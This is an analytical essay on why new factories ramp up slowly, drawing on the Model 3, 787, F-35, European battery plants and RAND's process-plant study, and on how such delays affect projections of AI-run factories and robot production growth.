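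| Supplier shortage | first 787 ramp | F-35, second 787 ramp, OneWeb, Optimus |
| Defects and rework | second 787 ramp until 2022 | F-35, first 787 ramp |
| Approval or acceptance | none | second 787 ramp, F-35 |
| A later stage that can't absorb output | Amazon in 2026, OneWeb in 2022 | Model 3 in early 2019 |

Some of these judgements are close calls. Suppliers could turn out to be the main cause of the Optimus delay, and no single cause clearly dominated the second 787 ramp after 2022.

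Unfinished designs affected five of the seven ramps. This problem can be hard to distinguish from a supplier shortage, as at OneWeb. A fault in a new process usually lowers output straight away, but a design fault can stay hidden for years, as on the F-35.

Waiting for approval was not the main cause of delay in any of the ramps. Regulators and customers did halt deliveries of the 787 and the F-35, but they did so because the aircraft had faults. Without inspectors, Boeing would have delivered more 787s in 2021, but those aircraft would have had the same gaps in the fuselage. Tesla's wait for a permit in Berlin is a better example of a delay caused by approval itself.

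### Why fixing one bottleneck exposes the next

A slow step prevents later steps from being tested at full speed. If a line gets parts for only 500 cars a week, its owner can't find out whether final assembly would work at 5,000 and has to rely on an engineer's estimate.

When faults appear one after another, several short repairs can become one long delay. Suppose a line has four faults and each takes two months to fix. If engineers can see all four at the start and have enough people, they finish in two months, but they need eight if each fault appears only after they have fixed the previous one. At the start of each repair, the company can honestly tell investors that it is two months from full output, because it knows of only one fault. Tesla's repeated postponements by a quarter and Boeing's repeated delays to the first 787 delivery both fit this pattern.

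Companies can find some faults earlier by stockpiling parts and running each section of the line separately, as Tesla did with several Model 3 lines. But a short run doesn't reveal parts that wear out, suppliers that can't keep up, or problems at a later stage outside the factory. The Model 3's bottleneck moved from battery modules to final assembly and then to deliveries, and Amazon's moved from satellites to rockets. A company may have less control over its bottleneck as the ramp goes on.

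### RAND's study of new process plants

These cases can show how ramps go wrong but not how often, because they are well known partly for being late. The best evidence on frequency is old and comes from a different kind of factory. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential records on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants from 34 companies. The RAND Corporation did the study for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know how far to trust plans for synthetic fuel plants.

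For 43 of the process plants, Merrow and colleagues had monthly output as a percentage of design capacity. Output averaged about 40% in the first three months and 72% in months 7 to 12, with a standard deviation of 30 points in the later period. Planners usually assumed 85% to 95%, but 22 of the 43 plants fell short of 85%.

About ten plants produced less than half of their design capacity. Their owners later permanently lowered the stated capacity of many of them and lost money on most. Merrow and colleagues thought a plant that still worked badly after a year would seldom improve much without substantial new investment. Assembly lines seem different, since output of the Model 3 and the 787 kept rising for much longer than a year.

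Four characteristics predicted most of the variation in output:

$$P = 85.8 - 9.7N + 0.33B - 4.1W - 17.9S$$

$P$ is output in months 7 to 12 as a percentage of design capacity, and $N$ is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially. $B$ is the percentage of the equations for heat and material flows that engineers could base on data from earlier plants. $W$ is the engineers' 0-to-5 rating of how much trouble they had with waste handling during development. $S$ is 1 for a plant that mainly handles solids and 0 for one that handles liquids or gases.

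Each new step lowered output by nearly 10% of design capacity. The formula predicts that a liquids plant with three new steps, half of its equations based on earlier plants and a waste rating of 2 would produce 65% of design capacity, compared with 94% if it had no new steps. For an otherwise identical plant that handled solids, the formula predicts 47%.

The simple averages show much the same pattern. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and the other 34 averaged 66%. Plants that handled solids did especially badly, at 49%, probably because engineers understood the behaviour of solids less well and had data from earlier plants for only about a quarter of the equations.

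The number of new steps predicted a plant's output better than their share of all the steps or their share of the plant's cost. Once Merrow and colleagues had accounted for new technology, the total number of steps made no difference, and they found no effect of plant size at all. They explained that the steps in a process plant are connected, so one failure can stop the whole plant, but steps that companies have already used commercially rarely fail. This supports counting only new parts and steps, as Musk's rule does. But RAND measured how much a plant made after a fixed time, so its results can't show that the time needed to ramp up rises in proportion to the number of new steps.

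The formula explains about 90% of the variation in its own sample, but it would probably do worse on new plants because Merrow and colleagues chose its four characteristics from about two dozen candidates, using only 43 plants. It also gives unrealistic results at the extremes, so it is unsuitable for a robot with 10,000 new parts. It predicts 119% of design capacity for the easiest possible plant, and zero output for an otherwise average plant with a little over nine new steps.

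### Learning during a ramp

Even a well-run ramp starts with many defects. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, 2013) tracks nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one model year. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. If they fell at a steady percentage rate, they halved about every four and a half weeks. The plant was established and had experienced managers, so these figures give an idea of an ordinary car launch.

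When the plant added a second shift some weeks after the launch, the new shift's defect rate started at about the level the first shift had reached by then. Most of the learning was therefore in the plant's equipment and procedures, not in individual workers' knowledge.

Learning also takes effort that could have gone into production. Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn modelled this trade-off in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. Early experiments use up capacity when selling prices are often highest, but they are worth more than later ones because the factory benefits from them for longer.

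In a hypothetical example, a line makes 1,000 units a week, half of them good. Engineers use a fifth of the line for experiments for five weeks, which reduces output by 500 good units. The yield then rises to 60%, so the line makes 100 more good units every week. If the product sells for 50 weeks, experiments that begin in week 1 add a net 4,000 good units, while those that begin in week 40 add only 100.

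In the model, running a line faster also causes more defects. A company that pushes for a burst rate in the first months may therefore make more scrap and delay the experiments that would reduce it.

Small improvements in yield can be worth a lot while capacity is scarce. In *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, Bohn and Terwiesch calculated that raising yield by three percentage points in hard disk drive manufacturing could be worth about 6% of gross revenue. If a factory that can sell everything it makes raises its yield from 50% to 53%, for example, it has 6% more good units to sell from the same materials and machines.

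Changing the process during a ramp makes learning harder. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, describe a factory's knowledge of its process with an equation that can be simplified to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,\ell - b\,c$$

where $K$ is knowledge, $\ell$ the effort put into learning, $c$ the rate at which engineers change the process, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A change may improve the process in the long run, but it makes some existing knowledge useless. In the model, it can pay to delay changes even if they cost nothing to make. Delay is best when the factory starts with little knowledge, the product will sell for only a short time, demand grows steeply and the process is hard to learn.

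Intel has used exact copying in its chip factories since about 1991. It installs the same equipment in a new factory as in the development plant, even if better machines have come out since, and puts off changes until yields are high. Terwiesch and Xu compared two of Intel's ramps. Yields dropped after the move to volume production for the last process Intel introduced without exact copying, but continued from the development plant's level for a later, copied process. Intel's foundation helped fund the study. Most of Intel's competitors preferred to keep changing their processes. Terwiesch and Xu's model covers only process changes, but a product change usually requires one, which makes the F-35 and Optimus ramps look harder than they needed to be.

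A factory that closely copies another may still perform worse at first than the original did by the end of its ramp. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some knowledge from process development is specific to the plant where engineers gained it, so it is lost when they move the process elsewhere.

Knowledge may also fade if production slows. Using labour records for the Lockheed L-1011, Benkard estimated that 40% of it is lost in a year. The L-1011 needed more hours of labour per aircraft after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard also found that experience with one version carried over only partly to the next.

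The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a challenge to this view. Economists looked at the cost of building the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners around labour strikes. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike and soon returned to normal. During the strikes, managers and supervisors filled in for the absent workers on the line.

A strike is a mild test of forgetting because it is short and most of the workers come back. It can't rule out forgetting over several years of low output and layoffs, as happened with the 787. But it suggests that an aircraft maker keeps much of its knowledge as long as its managers stay, which fits what Levitt and colleagues found in the car plant. Benkard's 40% figure therefore looks too high for a short stoppage.

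### Battery factories in Europe

Newer evidence from many plants comes from European battery factories. *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production*, a white paper by Fraunhofer and RWTH Aachen University, puts the typical delay to the start of production at three to nine months and the average at over seven. Factories commonly scrap 15% to 30% of what they make in the first years of production and still scrap about 10% after five years.

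Fraunhofer estimates that a factory with a capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours a year loses €1.1 million in profit for each day of delay. A seven-month delay would therefore cost about €230 million. Each percentage point of scrap adds about €10 million a year in costs.

Battery cells are hard to ramp partly because faults can stay hidden for long periods. Making a cell for a car can take up to 140 steps, and workers may discover a fault in an electrode only when they charge the cell near the end of the process. By then the line may have made many more cells with the same fault.

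Fraunhofer reports that these problems also affected established Asian manufacturers that planned to copy their factories almost exactly in Europe. The equipment may be the same, but in Europe these manufacturers had to find new workers and suppliers and deal with language barriers. This is a reason not to read too much into Tesla's success in Shanghai. Fraunhofer and the university both offer companies help with ramps, so they have some interest in making ramps look difficult. Their delay figures also measure the start of production, and reaching a sustained rate may take much longer.

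Many announced battery factories may never open. *Forecasting Battery Cell Production in Europe* (Wicke, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 existing and planned projects. Companies had announced over 2.2 terawatt-hours of yearly capacity by 2030, and the researchers expected them to build 54% to 75% of it. Eleven very large projects had already failed, and nine others were delayed or uncertain.

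Those percentages are a forecast. Wicke and colleagues asked experts how much each of 11 factors, such as financing and experience, affects a project's chances, then used the answers to run simulations. About two-thirds of the projects were still at the planning stage. Northvolt, the best-known European battery start-up, went bankrupt in Sweden a month after the paper came out.

### Which factories get noticed

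Journalists write about late factories more than punctual ones, so a list of well-known ramps will contain too many failures. Let $p$ be the share of all factories that are late, and suppose a late factory is $k$ times as likely to attract attention. The share of late factories among those that attract attention is then

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

Suppose a late factory is five times as likely to become well known as one that is on time. If half of all factories are late, 83% of the well-known ones are late. If only 30% are late, the figure is still 68%. Someone who knows only the famous cases therefore can't easily tell which rate is right. Success stories have the same problem, since people remember Shanghai and Willow Run for their very high output.

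Averages can also be too favourable. If an owner cancels a factory before production, it has no start date, so an average delay like Fraunhofer's excludes it. Eleven failed projects would barely change that average if each were counted as a year late, but their failure matters a great deal to anyone who was relying on their output.

RAND tried to reduce this problem by asking companies not to choose a plant solely because its cost or output had differed from expectations. But the companies made the final choice, and they may have preferred not to share their worst plants. Merrow and colleagues also left out 14 of 58 plants because of missing data. On the other hand, they looked for plants with more new technology than usual, which lowers the average output. It's unclear which effect was larger.

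### Why companies announce too much

A high stated capacity helps a company raise money. Investors value a factory by what it might earn, so the factory with the most ambitious schedule often looks like the best investment. Funded plans would be too optimistic even if every company were honest, because investors would be most likely to fund the plans that happened to err most on the side of optimism.

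In the US, the legal risk of missing a production target is small. In 2021 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's goal of making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017. US law generally protects statements about future plans if the company includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

Customers also give companies a reason to promise early dates. An airline that needs aircraft in four years may order from a competitor if the manufacturer says six. If the manufacturer promises four and delivers late, it may have to compensate the airline, but only years after winning the order.

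Governments can reward announcements through subsidies and licences. Wicke and colleagues attribute delays in European projects by Tesla, Northvolt and the Norwegian start-up Freyr to generous US subsidies for battery production. A company can announce a factory in one country and still build in another that offers better terms, so some announced capacity is closer to an option than a plan. With a licence, the incentive can change over time. Amazon had good reason to look fast when it applied for its satellite network, and to blame its rocket suppliers once it needed a waiver.

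Some targets are meant to push staff. A chief executive might set a date that engineers have a 20% chance of meeting, hoping they will work faster than they would towards a safer one. That may be sensible inside the company, but it misleads investors if they take the date for a forecast.

Companies can also be wrong without exaggerating. If a ramp needs five suppliers and each is 80% likely to be on time, the chance that all five are on time is 33%. A manager who hears five truthful, fairly confident answers may announce a date the company will probably miss.

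The RAND study suggests that honest error matters at least as much as exaggeration. If companies mostly inflated their figures to attract money, plants with familiar technology should also have fallen well short of design capacity, but they averaged 94% of it. Companies may exaggerate more about new technology, because outsiders find it harder to check. Merrow and colleagues expected deliberate underestimates of cost to be less common in private projects than in weapons programmes, where government involvement can weaken competition. They didn't measure motives directly.

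### How late to expect a new factory to be

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. No class covers every kind of factory, and the available ones measure different things.

| Reference class | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 process plants with no new steps | 94% of design capacity in months 7 to 12 | very few plants, and old |
| 34 process plants with new steps | 66% of design capacity in months 7 to 12 | old, and not assembly lines |
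| European battery factories | production starts 3 to 9 months late, over 7 on average | leaves out cancelled plants and the time to full rate |
| Model 3 and first 787 ramp | full rate 15 and 51 months late | well known partly because they were late |

A reasonable central estimate is that a factory with a new product or process will begin to sustain its promised rate about a year late. That is longer than the average delay in starting a battery factory, because more delays usually follow the start, and a little shorter than the Model 3's delay. The delay could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about four years. In the second half of its first year, such a factory might produce about two-thirds of its stated capacity, though anything from a third to nearly all of it would be unsurprising. These ranges are partly judgement, because nobody has published ramp delays for a large random sample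 of factories.

A new factory also has a substantial chance of never coming near its stated capacity. Nearly a quarter of the RAND plants were still below half of that level in the second half-year, and Wicke and colleagues' forecast implies that companies won't build a quarter to a half of the battery capacity announced for Europe by 2030. An average delay in months leaves out both kinds of failure.

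A close copy of a working factory should do much better, perhaps starting a few months late and producing 90% or more of its stated capacity within a year. There is less evidence for this, and it comes mainly from nine process plants, Intel's chip factories and Tesla's plant in Shanghai. The experience of Asian battery makers in Europe shows that a copy in a new country can still be late.

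## Projections of factories run by AI and what they assume about ramps

A company that wants a second factory today also needs a second set of workers. Several researchers have asked what would happen if AI systems and robots could do all the work. Factories could then make the steel, machine tools and robots for more factories, which could do the same, so output would compound.

The speed depends on how much a factory makes in a year compared with what it cost. If $q$ is yearly output per dollar of capital, $s$ the share of output that goes into new capital and $\delta$ the share of capital that wears out each year, the growth rate $g$ and the doubling time $T$ are

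$$g = s\,q - \delta, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

Suppose $100 million worth of factories produce $70 million of new equipment a year, all of it goes into more factories, and 10% of the capital wears out each year. Then $g$ is 0.6 and the capital doubles in 14 months.

The formula treats new equipment as fully productive as soon as it is built. Tesla's battery module line and Boeing's final assembly plant took much longer to get there, so a projection of this kind depends a lot on how it accounts for the delay before full production.

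### Davidson and Hadshar's two ratios

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, used two methods to estimate that fully automated factories could at first double about once a year.

The first compares the value that US manufacturers add in a year with the capital they use. Davidson and Hadshar print these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. Manufacturers added $2.68 trillion in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the bureau's capital figures, lists $2.8 trillion of capital that year for makers of non-durable goods alone. The error doesn't affect the result, because the ratio is 0.48 either way.

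At that ratio, factories that reinvested all their output would double their capital in about 17 months, ignoring wear. To double it in a year, they would need to make 44% more with the same equipment. Longer running hours might supply that, since most plants stand idle for part of the week. But expanding manufacturing this way also requires mines, power stations and roads, and the ratio leaves out the capital invested in them.

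The second method uses a robot's payback time, which is its cost divided by the value of a year's work. A robot that pays for itself in a year can fund a second one by the end of that year. But this method bases the value of the work on human wages. Once robots were plentiful, the price of their work would fall and the payback time would lengthen.

Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for slow construction, but neither ratio accounts for ramps. This omission matters more in a fast-growing economy than in today's. If capital grows 3% a year, only a small share of factories are new at any time, and their early troubles barely affect the average. If capital doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old, so a ratio measured on established factories is a poor guide to the typical factory.

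### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added figures for the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

With a single industry, the calculation would be simple. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 8 cents of equipment and requires 70 cents of capital. That leaves 42 cents for expansion, so output can grow by 0.42/0.70, or 0.6 a year. With many industries, the same condition is

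$$(I - A - D)\,x = g\,B\,x$$

Here $x$ is the list of outputs, $A$ the materials each industry uses up, $D$ the equipment it has to replace, $B$ the capital it needs per dollar of output, and $I$ the identity matrix. Only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible $g$. Machinery makes up 17% of output in that mix, compared with 1% in the US today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 5%.

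Binder then added costs and delays one at a time. The table gives the yearly growth rate and, in brackets, the doubling time. "Emergency use" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Included so far | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
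| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and equipment lags | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The lags add only about two months to each doubling, while consumption can add a year.

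The robots in the model cost $30,000 each. If robots were ten times as expensive and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, then before counting mining or lags, growth under emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18. Binder later wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Early robots are likely to be expensive if they come from a production line that is still ramping up.

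### Half the construction time

The lags are small partly because of how Binder measures them. The effective lag is the average wait between committing capital to a factory and getting full output from it. Binder points out that builders commit capital over the course of construction. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so the average is about three. He therefore counts roughly half the construction time toward the lag.

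This is sound for construction if spending is fairly even. But the count stops when the building is finished, when the owner has already committed all of the capital. Any ramp that follows delays the return on all of it, so the halving no longer applies.

Even Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fast cases, shows how much this can leave out. Binder gives its construction time as 168 days, which would make the lag under three months. Tesla gave ten months, and the plant probably didn't sustain its listed rate until about a year after trial production began. Because it was making cars during that year, only part of the year counts as lost, but that part was still more than half the construction time.

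Binder's final figures use a six-month lag for structures, although he thinks robots working around the clock could cut it to two or three months. The difference could cover a short ramp. But the lag for equipment is only one month, which has to cover transport, installation and testing. Tesla took far longer than that to get its automated line in Nevada working.

He also tested much longer lags. With two years for structures and six months for equipment, growth under emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46, again leaving out the extra cost of mining. The economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 11. So in this model, even a severe delay would greatly slow compound growth but wouldn't stop it.

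### Reshaping today's economy

Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but far too little machinery for the fastest-growing mix of industries, and it would need time to change. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to reach that mix without cutting anyone's living standards. It tracks energy production, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital.

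| Average lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2.4 years | 1.4 years later |
| half a year | 4.1 years | 1.9 years later |
| one year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years later |

These figures assume emergency use and that all output above today's consumption is reinvested. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which gives a first doubling after about four years.

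Delays slow growth much more here than in the mature economy. Each extra half-year of lag adds at least a year and a half to the first doubling, because each stage has to wait for the one before it. For example, the economy has to build the machines that build power stations before it can build the power stations.

Binder found that tearing down shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most, since much of the existing capital is housing and most of the rest is in use.

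He admits that lags may be longer than he estimates at first, while builders are still learning automated construction. The model starts with a mature automated economy, so it leaves out the period in which robots would be new, unreliable and scarce. But companies would probably have shifted towards robots and machinery before full automation arrived, which would shorten the transition.

### Objections to the input-output approach

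One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't looked into the question in detail and that his tables could be hiding the problem inside a larger sector. The reader answered that it was still unclear whether money could expand such a complex industry that quickly.

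The reader has the stronger argument. An input-output table measures how much a part costs, which is a poor guide to whether a shortage of it can stop production. A dispute over one kit of wing ribs halted Boeing's 777 freighter line for months, yet the tables would record those ribs as a tiny purchase from the aircraft parts industry.

Other objections are that companies would adopt the technology slowly. Binder argues that this would only postpone the boom, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That argument holds for a delay that happens once, but a ramp delay would recur with every generation of factories. Each generation has to wait for the previous one to supply its machines, so the delay would lower the growth rate itself. A wartime government can pay for new plants even if the earlier ones are late, but a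 self-copying economy has no outside source of machines.

Binder thinks regulation would push the factories into more permissive places, whose neighbours would then feel pressure to follow. He also calculates that if machines could do all but one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is persuasive if the remaining task is simple, but few of those workers would know how to diagnose a faulty production line.

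Some of Binder's assumptions are cautious. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that keeping today's production methods is too conservative, since companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and designed them around human bodies. New methods could be much more productive, but their untested steps would bring back the main cause of slow ramps. In the process plants RAND studied, each step that nobody had used commercially cut early output by almost 10% of design capacity. An automated economy could copy factories that work or replace them with better ones, but it probably couldn't get the full benefit of both.

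In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who reposted the interview on a discussion forum objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder describes his main result as a maximum rate.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In a narrower analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière asked how many robots ordinary companies could make, with human engineers and workers in charge, if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. They left out the effect of robots building more robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones.

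They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. In their main scenario, growth slows somewhat and companies are making about 200,000 a year when demand jumps at the end of 2027.

Denain and Rivière think China could build new factories in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though most Western countries would take much longer. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid production before the end of 2030.

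Gearboxes are the other limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint of a robot needs a precise gearbox, or reducer, to trade speed for strength. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid has six planetary gearboxes and four of a type called cycloidal. The world makes about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second each year. Even if robots got all of them, either type would cap production at

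$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{4} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

Robots with more dexterous hands could strain gearbox supply further. Denain and Rivière put the current Optimus at around 50 actuators per hand, and say that if much of the industry adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many gearboxes or more. But making gearboxes doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Existing plans would raise gearbox output to about four times today's level by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider 10 to 30 times plausible if demand jumps.

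| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if gearbox output expands aggressively and several waves of factories finish on schedule |
| over 15 million | only if things go unusually well, probably with simpler hands |

Applying growth rates from past demand shocks, such as wartime tank production, gave a forecast of 10 to 30 million. Counting factories and parts lowered that forecast by half or more.

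The result in the middle row depends heavily on the condition "on schedule". If the first wave of factories reached its promised rate a year late, as is reasonable to expect for a new product, the industry would lose one of its two productive years.

### RoboFab

Denain and Rivière also estimated how much factory space it takes to build robots. They used RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American robot maker Agility. It makes roughly 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but its stated capacity is 10,000. They assumed that this target was slightly overstated and that the plant would make 60% of it.

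Denain and Rivière's projection is the only one here that reduces a company's stated capacity. They don't explain the 60%, but it is close to the roughly 65% reached by Tesla's Berlin plant and by the plants with new process steps that RAND studied. RoboFab itself is at 5% or less, so even the reduced figure is a forecast.

The result is about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, a little below the 0.1 vehicles that a car factory makes. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At RoboFab's best current rate, it would take 1.4 billion square feet. The 60% cut increases the number of factories needed but adds no time for the ramp.

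Staffing could be a bigger problem than Denain and Rivière suggest. They estimate that the 20 plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot across the plants' 110 million square feet comes to nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière note that RoboFab implies more workers than a car factory does, but they expect economies of scale to reduce the number. It would have to fall by 85% to reach the top of their range.

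### Turning car factories into robot factories

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made a much larger estimate by weight. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from world production of 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If the car industry switched to robots and half of its capacity by weight survived the change, it could make

$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500}{80} \times 0.5 \approx 840 \text{ million robots a year}$$

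Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could reach that number in under five years, because car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

Readers objected that a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Todd agreed that a further factor of two would be reasonable, but said it hardly mattered in an estimate meant to be right only to the nearest factor of ten. He gave a similar answer to the objection that people would still want cars, saying that if only half the factories converted, they could still make half a billion robots.

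Gearboxes are a more serious difficulty. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal gearboxes as the world makes now, and a car plant's presses and paint shops would not help make them. Another reader suggested that the batteries would take ten times current lithium production, which seems too high. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and a billion robots with 2 kilowatt-hours each would need about another 2 billion.

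Todd says a shortage of some particular part could be a bottleneck, and that growth would take much longer without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or about 17 years if output doubles annually. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* similarly estimates 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make the process 2 to 10 times faster.

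Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario "AI 2027", gave a faster estimate in reply to Todd. He guessed that a world run by people as determined as they were in the Second World War could go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. With superintelligent AI directing every step and governments removing obstacles, he expected the same increase to take about one year.

The five-year figure doesn't follow from the wartime record as Kokotajlo describes it. He recalls that production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in one or two years and then slowed to roughly a doubling each year. If robot production grew tenfold in each of the first two years and doubled in each of the next three, it would reach 8 million a year, less than 1% of a billion. Todd also noted that even wartime industry didn't grow tenfold for five years in a row.

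If output kept doubling after that, it would reach a billion in year 12. Kokotajlo's one year is a fifth of his five years, and shortening the 12 years by the same factor gives 2.4 years. That is still extremely fast, and it assumes that AI could speed up every part of the process equally.

### The robot economy in "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in 2025 as a detailed story of how superintelligent AI might arrive. In the story, AI systems direct human workers in special economic zones in 2028, where converted and newly built factories soon make a million robots a month. "AI 2027" takes the fastest industrial changes in history, chiefly wartime mobilisation, as its starting point and assumes that superintelligent AI could transform industry about five times faster.

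A million a month is 12 million a year, which is far below Kokotajlo's billion and not much above what Denain and Rivière consider plausible for companies run by people, although the scenario reaches that level two years earlier.

For the longer run, the paper notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy might copy itself about as quickly. Like Todd's estimate, this treats a kilogram of car as equal to a kilogram of whatever the new factory needs, but a car plant can't make its own presses. The comparison also assumes that the plant has finished its ramp.

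### Which delays each projection counts

Wartime growth rates measure what factories actually made, so they reflect the effects of late factories and missing parts. Projections based on these rates therefore include ramp friction implicitly, though they leave out programmes that failed. Davidson and Hadshar's ratios and Binder's tables describe established factories, so any friction in new factories has to be added separately.

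| Projection | Construction time | Partial output during the ramp | Capacity never reached | Supplier limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Hadshar | some allowance | no | no | no |
| Binder | yes, at about half its length | no, apart from slack in the lag for structures | no | for whole industries, not single parts |
| Denain and Rivière | yes, most of the first year | only through past growth rates | yes, RoboFab cut to 60% | yes, mainly gearboxes |
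| Todd | only within the five-year total | no | partly, by halving converted capacity | mentioned but not counted |
| Kokotajlo and "AI 2027" | only through wartime growth, then sped up about fivefold | only through wartime growth, then sped up | only through wartime growth | only through wartime growth, then sped up |

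## Which causes of delay AI could remove

A defender of the fastest projections could argue that slow ramps are a human problem, and that AI engineers much better and cheaper than people would solve it. How far this is true depends on what takes up the time in a ramp. Engineers usually get a new line working in rounds: they study a fault, make a change, run the line and look at the result. If $n$ is the number of rounds, $h$ the time spent thinking in each, and $w$ the time spent waiting for parts, installation and test runs, the ramp takes

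$$T = n\,(h + w)$$

Suppose a line needs ten rounds of changes, each with two weeks of thinking and three weeks of waiting, or 50 weeks in all. If AI made the thinking instant, the ramp would take 30 weeks. If AI also chose changes well enough to need only five rounds, the ramp would take 15 weeks. Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about how far AI could reduce the number of rounds.

### Twenty-two surprises in a computer company's factories

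The best evidence on whether thinking can replace trial is *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995), a study of two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed chips on the dots. The study covered 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose cause the company had found. Of these, 22 had surprised both the designers and the factory staff.

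| Where the missing information was | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| In the design laboratory, but designers didn't see that it mattered | 10 |
| In the factory, but designers didn't know it | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: engineers working on other steps created it later | 2 |

In one case, the chip-placing machine's camera couldn't read light yellow boards. Factory staff knew that board colours varied, but all the samples they had given the designers were green. In another, the designers had used adhesive tape instead of solder paste, because real solder would have made their laboratory subject to rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste pushed the chips sideways.

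For 15 of the 22 surprises, the necessary information existed while the designers were still at work. Von Hippel and Tyre thought that designers could anticipate more faults, but that this would be expensive because so many properties of a circuit board might matter. AI should help most with this kind of problem by making the analysis cheaper. It could check every known property of a board against every part of the machine, and ask factory staff about the rest.

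But 68% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because researchers identified the missing information after engineers had found the cause. An AI looking in advance would also raise false alarms. If it checked 100,000 combinations and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 15 real faults, and might need physical tests to tell them apart. Most of the faults present from the start also showed up within a month of installation, so preventing them might save less time than one would expect from their number.

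AI might prevent a few of the other seven. In one, engineers thinned the boards' plastic coating to solve an unrelated problem, and the thinner coating made the laser inspection unreliable. An AI running the whole factory could check a change like this for side effects on every other machine.

### Delays that better thinking could shorten

The study covers only two machines at one company, and most of the ramps in this history also had other kinds of delay. The table gives a rough judgement of how much very capable AI would reduce each kind.

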